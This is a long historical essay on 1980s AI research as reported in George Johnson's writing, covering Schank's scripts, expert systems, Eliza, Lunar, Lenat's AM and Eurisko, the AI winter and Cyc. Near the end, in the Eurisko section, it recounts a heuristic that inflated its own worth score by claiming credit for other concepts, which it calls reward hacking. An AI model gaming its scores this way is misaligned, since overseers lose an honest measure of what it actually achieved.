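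Circumscription is a good answer to the objection that logic can't handle the bird example, but it doesn't show that people reason that way. McCarthy didn't need it to, because he cared whether a system would "draw reasonable conclusions" in a wide enough range of circumstances. Even if human minds were kludges, as Minsky believed, a tidy machine might still be intelligent. Minsky's stronger objection is that nobody had built such a machine, while evolution had produced a working kludge in the human mind.

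### Schank and the restaurant

In 1977 the science writer Richard Restak thought Schank, with his bushy beard and black shoulder-length hair, looked like Rasputin. Six years later Schank was on the cover of *Psychology Today*, with shorter hair and a headline about his entry into the marketplace. His company, Cognitive Systems, sold programs that let people question a company's computer in English, using a limited vocabulary and certain sentence forms. He also ran a research group at Yale, whose work Johnson calls "as seminal as it is controversial". Schank told the Austin convention that part of him was devoted to building working systems and part to doing science.

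Johnson says little in Chapter 1 about what that science was, but he had described it in his first article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. Schank wanted programs to work out what a sentence was about. Johnson contrasts this with Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychoanalyst, which mostly looked for a few key words and turned the patient's own phrases into replies. Eliza would have responded just as readily to nonsense such as "My wxyz has az37".

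Schank did this by translating sentences into semantic primitives, basic units of meaning that a program leaves undefined and uses to define other meanings. ATRANS is the transfer of an abstract relationship such as ownership, PTRANS of a physical object, and MTRANS of mental information. A few more primitives, including PROPEL and INGEST, represented actions, and others represented physical and mental states. Schank theorized that any action could be broken down into a small number of these primitives.

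"Eliza bought a dictionary" involves two transfers of ownership. The dictionary passes from someone to Eliza, and money passes from Eliza to that person. The sentence mentions neither the money nor the seller, but the program's version includes both. "John told Mary that Bill was happy" becomes an MTRANS in which John transfers to Mary the statement that Bill has a mental state of 5. A program called Margie used structures like these to paraphrase simple English sentences.

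Johnson (1985), in *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, uses the work of William Woods to explain why a program needs primitives. Woods was a computer scientist who designed a system for answering questions about airline timetables. In a dictionary, "same" leads to "identical", which leads back to "the very same", so a reader who knew none of these words couldn't learn their meanings from the dictionary. Woods thought that children learn them by seeing pairs of identical objects. A computer without eyes can't do this, so a programmer has to supply its first concepts, or primitives. Woods compared such a machine to a person blind from birth, who can learn that two things have the same colour and reason correctly about them.

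The comparison applies to Schank's programs too. ATRANS lets a program infer that Eliza now owns the dictionary, but the program can make only the inferences about ownership that somebody has given it. Schank was also attempting something harder than Woods was. Woods needed only a few dozen primitives, such as FLIGHT and DEPART, because his program dealt only with timetables, while Schank wanted his primitives to cover anything a person might do.

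Understanding a story takes more than knowing what its sentences mean. Schank's group at Yale gave a program called Sam, the Script Applier Mechanism, a story in which John went to a restaurant, sat down, got mad and left. In its paraphrase, Sam added that John had been hungry and that a waiter didn't go to the table. Neither detail was in the story. Sam took both from a script, a stored outline of what usually happens when someone eats out. A waiter normally comes once the customer has sat down, but John got mad instead, so it is reasonable to guess that the waiter never came. The guess could still be wrong, since John might have gone there to meet a friend who didn't turn up.

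In the same article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Johnson suggests a harder story for Sam, in which John leaves with a waitress. She might be his girlfriend, and he might be angry because she had flirted with the cook. Or he might have been so furious at being ignored that he took her hostage. Sam would need general knowledge about human relationships and perhaps, Johnson writes, a hostage script. It would also need knowledge about chairs to really understand that John sat down.

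Johnson didn't try this story on the program, but his objection is strong and has the same form as the one about the bird. Sam could handle an ordinary meal because somebody had described one in advance. If every unusual meal needs another script, the programmer is back to listing exceptions.

### Simon and Newell at the edge of the picture

Johnson introduces Simon as a Nobel Prize-winning economist and respected AI researcher who was developing Bacon. He mentions Newell as a founder of the field and, later, as one of the veterans who denounced Hofstadter. Chapter 1 doesn't quote either man or describe what he was like. Neither appears in Johnson's prologue or in the fellowship articles.

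Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* that Newell, as a freshman in physics, became fascinated by the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* tried to teach heuristic reasoning. He took every class Polya taught, even those on interpolation and numerical integration. His research ran from early programs such as the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver to Soar, which was part of his final work on a unified theory of cognition.

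Simon comes across much more vividly in *This Could Be Important*, a memoir by the writer Pamela McCorduck. In the chapter *Herbert Simon*, she recalls talking with him over sherry for three and a half hours. He played the piano decently and gossiped perceptively about his colleagues. She regretted not asking him what it was like to be so much smarter than everyone he met.

### Scientists and Engineers

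Feigenbaum was about ten years younger than McCarthy and, in Johnson's telling, his opposite. He was clean-shaven, jovial and always ready to promote expert systems, and some detractors called him a cheerleader. He told Johnson that companies used to phone him several times a week to ask whether they could send someone to his laboratory, commission a project or have some software. Eventually he thought, "This sounds like a company," and in 1980 and 1981 he and his colleagues started two.

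Feigenbaum called the building of expert systems "knowledge engineering". The engineers interviewed experts, ran a first version of the program, and then added or changed rules until it worked. For the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, Feigenbaum and his associates helped design a system that gave advice on retrieving broken drill bits, a rare and expensive skill. One of the experts they had interviewed said in a promotional film that the program "thinks like I do on my best days every day". The remark doesn't show how well the program worked, but it explains the appeal of expert systems. A program that gives advice about drill bits doesn't need to know that a dropped glass may break, so Feigenbaum could build one without solving the problem that had occupied McCarthy for thirty years.

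McCarthy admired these programs but thought the way people built them was unaesthetic and limited what they could do. Stanford's AI researchers had divided into McCarthy's laboratory and Feigenbaum's Heuristic Programming Project. Johnson saw this disagreement developing across the field, and he calls the two sides Scientists and Engineers. The Scientists wanted a rigorous theory of intelligence, even if it took their whole careers. The Engineers wanted programs that worked now, and Johnson calls their approach "quick and dirty". The two sides also differed over how much to write down. In *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson reports that Feigenbaum had suggested compiling millions of if-then rules, many times McCarthy's ceiling.

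The names fit McCarthy and Feigenbaum best. Schank belonged to both groups. Minsky was a Scientist in his aims, but his picture of the mind as a kludge is closer to the way Feigenbaum's engineers tinkered with their rules than to McCarthy's axioms. He had also helped start Thinking Machines Corporation, which colleagues called "Marvco". Johnson recognized that the division wasn't clean and described it as a polarity, "the voltage that drives the field". He thought that theories led to applications, whose shortcomings then gave researchers something new to explain.

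### A century or ten years

McCarthy told Johnson that progress had been slower than he had hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". The goal was still a program that could do anything intellectual that people can do. He said somebody might have a brilliant idea at any time, and perhaps the field lacked only "one Einstein". But he thought AI was probably a difficult science like genetics, and that it might take just as long to understand. Johnson adds that about a century passed between Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

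It isn't clear when McCarthy's century began. If it started with the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, it would end in the 2050s, but in 1984 he thought the field was still near its beginning. The Dartmouth proposal shows that he had been more hopeful when he was younger. But he and his co-authors hoped only for an advance that summer, so the proposal is compatible with his later claim that he never thought the problems were almost solved.

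Minsky gave a similar figure. He thought his students' best programs were small steps in what might be "a hundred years of hard work" towards intelligent, humanlike machines. He was vaguer in his tutorial at Austin, where he defined intelligence as "the set of things we don't understand yet about what the mind does" and expected it to lose its mystery in the next "ten or a thousand years". That definition makes it hard to say when a machine would be intelligent, because what counts as intelligence shrinks every time researchers explain part of it.

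Minsky told the same audience that consciousness was no more mysterious than intelligence. He thought it only seems more mysterious because, when people think about thinking, consciousness "steps on itself and squashes itself". Once people learned to avoid this confusion, he thought, they would eventually be able to mechanize consciousness. This may explain why people find their own minds baffling, but it doesn't describe a mechanism for consciousness, and Minsky didn't say when he expected it to be mechanized.

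Simon and Newell had been much bolder in the 1950s. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

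Simon and Newell began by distinguishing two kinds of problem. Operations research dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods. But most executive decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, needs words rather than numbers. Simon and Newell believed that heuristic programs could now begin to solve such problems. They cited their own program for discovering proofs, written with J. C. Shaw, and another that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. They also cited a computer that designed small electric motors and one at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina's counterpoint. Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few", which makes the ten-year deadline look more daring.

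Simon and Newell claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They didn't promise general intelligence within ten years. "Visible" is vague, but it is hard to believe they meant a hundred years.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints much of the address, gives the date as 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The prediction about psychology depended on persuading psychologists as well as building machines. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Simon's peers resisted his view of thinking as computation before belatedly accepting it.

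Timing explains some of the difference between these forecasts. McCarthy and Minsky spoke to Johnson more than twenty-five years after Simon's address, when everyone in the field knew how hard the work was. Johnson doesn't mention the 1957 predictions in chapter 1 or in the fellowship articles, so readers of those pieces see only the founders' later, more patient views.

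## What did Johnson find plausible, and what did he think was overstated?

Much of the boldest talk about AI in 1984 came from companies selling it. In a brochure in the Austin exhibition hall, one company announced "We've built a better brain" and pointed out that expert systems don't get sick or resign. Johnson writes in chapter 1 of *Machinery of the Mind* that the salesmen sometimes sounded like carnival barkers. He took the programs more seriously, but his opinion of them changed while he was reporting the book.

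### Expert systems

Mycin was an expert system for diagnosing bacterial infections. One of its rules applied to patients with primary bacteremia, an infection of the blood. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, the program treated this as "suggestive evidence" of bacteroides, a type of bacterium. A computer could chain a few hundred rules like this to reach a diagnosis.

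Johnson objects in chapter 1 that Mycin had no model of the human body or of how its organs interact. It had a rule linking the gut to bacteroides, but not the reason a doctor would know, which is that these bacteria normally live there. Caduceus, a more sophisticated medical program from the University of Pittsburgh, didn't include the fact that blood flows through arteries and veins. Prospector, which gave advice on where to look for minerals, had rules for identifying geological formations but no information about what sedimentation was. This is a good objection to calling the programs intelligent, and it explains why they would fail outside their specialties. It doesn't show that their advice was bad, and Johnson gives no figures in chapter 1 for how often Mycin was right.

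Johnson had been less critical in his first article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. There he wrote that Caduceus could already solve most of the diagnostic problems published each month in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that Prospector "has discovered" a major copper deposit in British Columbia and a molybdenum deposit in Washington State, both of which human specialists had missed. The book repeats these claims in almost the same words, but attributes them to people who "said" Caduceus could do this and "reported" that Prospector had found the minerals. Johnson then complains that journalists and publicists rarely emphasized how superficial the programs' intelligence was. He doesn't mention in chapter 1 that his own first article had the same fault.

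By November 1984, in *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson was already calling the intelligence of expert systems "fairly superficial". McCarthy's Austin lecture on common sense may have influenced him, since he cites it immediately after criticizing Mycin and Prospector. But "said" and "reported" only make the claims more cautious, and a reader still can't tell from them whether Prospector really found the copper.

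Johnson also took a calculation in the first article too seriously. Japan was paying for research on machines that could draw a billion logical inferences a second. A person drawing one inference a second would need about thirty years to follow one second of such a machine's work, and Johnson thought it would be tempting to consider the machine smarter than its makers. The arithmetic is right, but the number of steps is a poor measure of intelligence, since a computer adding up a billion grocery bills would also do more than anyone could check in a lifetime.

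### Conversations with Eliza and Lunar

Johnson was most sceptical when he could try a program himself. In the same article, he explains that Eliza, the imitation psychoanalyst, relied largely on four tricks. It spotted key words and recycled the patient's phrases. When neither worked, it took a noncommittal remark from a list, such as a request for an example. Its cleverest trick was to store an early statement and return to it much later. In Eliza's most famous conversation, a patient mentions bullies and the program asks whether this is connected with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there, a question it would also have asked if she had said "cantaloupes".

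Johnson bought a version of Eliza for personal computers for $49.95 and saw through it in about ten minutes. When he typed that he was proud of his human ability to reason, Eliza asked why he said "your human ability to reason". He knew the program had only changed "my" to "your", but he still found the reply ominous. He also noticed that books and articles had reprinted the same famous conversation dozens of times because Eliza so rarely made sense. Readers who had seen only that conversation were judging the program by its best output.

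Lunar, the program that William Woods wrote to answer geologists' questions about moon rocks, was a much more serious attempt. Its first part analyzed a question's grammar as if it were a maze, following a path word by word and backing up at dead ends. Woods improved this method by letting the program remember what it had found, for example that a verb was singular, and revise earlier guesses. This part would still accept "The gasoline can watched Mary explode", which is grammatical but meaningless. A second part therefore turned the question into a procedure for searching NASA's table of samples. To find the average concentration of aluminum in high alkali rocks, for instance, the program had to select the right samples, look up the aluminum in each and calculate the average. Woods thought that understanding a question meant having such a procedure.

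Geologists tried Lunar at a conference in January 1971. In *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, Johnson reports that it handled about 90 percent of 111 requests, counting the 12 percent that failed because of small bugs Woods's team quickly fixed. Without those, the figure is about 78 percent. Woods advised taking the results with "several grains of salt".

A graduate student in psychology asked five questions before finding one that Lunar could understand. One of them was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" Lunar's grammar didn't cover "all your", its table contained no weights, and the program had no concept of ownership. The geologists had done better partly because they knew what a geological database was likely to contain. Johnson's example of the student is a good check on the 90 percent figure, which depended on who was asking as well as on how much English the program could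 handle.

### Lenat's discovery programs

Johnson was much more impressed by Lenat. Before Eurisko, Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, which had no particular problem to solve. According to Johnson's article on Eurisko, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections of objects, and several hundred heuristics. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to try a more general version if examples were scarce.

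AM went from combining sets to addition, and then to multiplication. A heuristic about studying the inverse of an interesting operation led it to divisors. Another, about looking at extreme cases, led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. It also arrived at a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM's results got worse. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example, and the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets weren't suited to numbers. Johnson describes this decline in the article but leaves it out of chapter 1, where AM runs unattended for several nights and, "in a sense", reinvents arithmetic.

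In *AM*, published in the same month as Johnson's article, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory they contained. They used the program AM as their example because its techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. Other researchers can't build on a program's success if they don't know what caused it.

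Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, stressing how much AM's discoveries had depended on how it represented concepts. Lenat had set out the main point in *EURISKO* a year earlier. AM made small changes to pieces of Lisp code that stood for mathematical concepts. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. This explanation makes AM less mysterious and less impressive, since some of its mathematical ability came from McCarthy's language.

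AM's discovery of numbers shows how this worked. Lenat had given it a test for whether two lists were equal. AM generalized the test by dropping the comparison of items and checking only that both lists ended together, which made it a test for whether they had the same length. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1987) reports that the program then looked for a way to turn lists of the same length into identical lists, and did it by replacing every item with T. The lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T). Lenat looked at these rows of Ts and named them "Numbers". They do behave like numbers, so AM had found something real, but Lenat recognized it as arithmetic. AM never used this method again, because it couldn't do anything with the method's results.

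Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success in its behavior but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. That is a little unfair to Lenat, who did try to explain both, and to Haase, who rebuilt parts of his programs. But Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, observed that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough.

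Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, which treated its heuristics as concepts it could analyze and change. For the Traveller tournament, it designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, while most opponents had about twenty agile ones. In its first battle, it lost fifty ships and destroyed nineteen of the enemy's twenty. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again.

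Johnson writes that Eurisko discovered its principles "with some help from its inventor", an odd phrase given that Lenat credited himself with 60 percent of the work. Lenat had also entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* argued that Lenat was probably the real winner and used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Lenat, however, wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs. The percentages were his estimate, and nobody outside the project could easily check them. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer's account of finding the code in public archives in 2023, White_Flame notes that Lenat had guarded Eurisko's code closely. Johnson's article quotes only Lenat, so it is weaker evidence than his reports on Eliza and Lunar.

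He does end the article with one of Eurisko's failures. Every concept in the program had a score for its worth and a label naming its creator. Lenat noticed that the score of one new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic was only finding the most valuable new concepts and putting its own name on them as their creator. Johnson writes that it had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Researchers now call this reward hacking. The program had found an ingenious way to raise a score without any understanding of the score's purpose.

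### Schank's warning and Fredkin's mouse

The last session at Austin was a panel on whether AI was heading for a dark age. Johnson quotes only Schank, who said that researchers had forgotten they were there to do science. The transcript in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) supports the substance of the quotation, but Johnson's ellipses leave out a good deal.

In chapter 1, the speech follows a passage about the dangerously high expectations of businesses, government agencies and the public, but Schank said he was worried "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low". He meant that researchers had stopped expecting enough of themselves as scientists. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was concerned about large companies that set up AI groups with hardly any trained people. He worried that when those groups disappointed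 them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials and research money would dry up.

Johnson also leaves out Schank's best evidence that AI had promised too much, which was a prediction Schank himself had gotten wrong. Ten years before the panel, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that his goals were too hard, and Schank had answered that he could reach them in ten years. He told the panel that he hadn't, and that he might not in fifty years.

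The other panelists were more hopeful than Schank, so by quoting only him, Johnson made the panel sound gloomier than it was. Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the session, described an "AI Winter" in which the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles failed, every start-up went bankrupt and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects, but he thought even a milder version was unlikely. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would give up on AI, since they would still have some useful programs. Ron Ohlander, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue.

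Johnson treated Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, differently. Fredkin told him that machines would inevitably surpass people, because each new machine could start with everything the earlier ones had learned. He predicted that they would make more progress in fifty thousand seconds, about fourteen hours, than humans had made in fifty thousand years, and that they would eventually have little to do with people. If someone asked two of them what they were discussing, they might say "things in general", because no human could follow the rest. Fredkin even suspected that intelligent beings had arranged some of the strange things astronomers see, such as smoke rings larger than our galaxy.

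"But it's easy to get carried away," Johnson writes, and he follows Fredkin upstairs to his computer. Fredkin was writing a program in which a simulated mouse searched a maze for food and tried to avoid cats, snakes and mongooses. He hoped to develop it into a general learning system, but he was still typing in the code and looking for bugs. The scene is funny and fair about how little Fredkin had to show for his ideas, but it is a weak argument against the forecast, which was about what the whole field would eventually achieve.

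### After the book

The AI winter arrived soon after *Machinery of the Mind*. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its AI spending, and many start-ups closed. Schank had predicted this better than the more hopeful panelists. The downturn came partly from disappointment with AI, but also because ordinary workstations had become good enough to run Lisp more cheaply.

*Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) describes how hard it was to turn research into products. Schank's company built a program that read very similar messages about international bank transfers. It took about thirty person-years, on top of the earlier research at Yale, and much of that time went into details such as the abbreviations of bank names. Johnson complained that expert systems were superficial, and Schank's example shows that even a narrow, shallow program could require an enormous amount of knowledge.

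Lenat tried to write down far more. At Austin he announced that he was leaving Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research company jointly funded by several computer and chip manufacturers. Johnson reports the move but doesn't mention Cyc, the project Lenat started in 1984 to encode common sense by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu as saying that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it was supposed to start learning by reading and running its own scientific experiments.

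Johnson had imagined something similar in his first article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. He wrote that if programmers connected enough everyday knowledge, the program might "reach a critical mass" and something like intelligence might seem to arise, but he called this only a thought experiment. He was more doubtful in chapter 1, where he thought the thousand programmers of his bird example would fail even if they spent years on a "marathon, federally funded commonsense programming project".

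Cyc came very close to testing that opinion. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total effort at 2,000 person-years, the equivalent of a thousand people working for two years. The project produced about 30 million rules, 300 times the upper limit McCarthy had hoped for, and cost $200 million. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. After forty years, it is hard to believe that it just needed more rules, as its defenders could argue.

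Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, in which the system was meant to show the reasoning behind each choice. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it. More than thirty researchers, including Chaudhri and Baru, have since proposed a new resource of this kind in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

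AI in 2026 gets most of its everyday knowledge from data. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to write a rule about sparrows with broken wings. Johnson's first article mentions Induce, an early program that learned to recognize a dozen soybean diseases from hundreds of examples. In chapter 1, Patrick Winston of MIT hopes for expert systems that people won't have to spoon-feed. But when Johnson discusses common sense in that chapter, he offers McCarthy's new logic as the alternative to endless rules. He was right that people couldn't write all the rules, but he didn't foresee that learning would make most of them unnecessary.

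Explicit symbols remain useful for checking what these models produce. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a symbolic language in which a computer can check every step by fixed rules. AM had proposed Goldbach's conjecture based on a pattern in its examples but had no way to prove it. The new models can find a proof using learned methods, while the program that checks it works much as the symbolic researchers of the 1980s would have expected.

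Fredkin's forecast also looks less fanciful now than it did beside his unfinished maze. A computer has settled a question that had been open since 1991, which is much closer to what he had in mind than a mouse avoiding mongooses. Machines still haven't surpassed people in the way he described, though, and nothing has made his theory of the smoke rings more likely.
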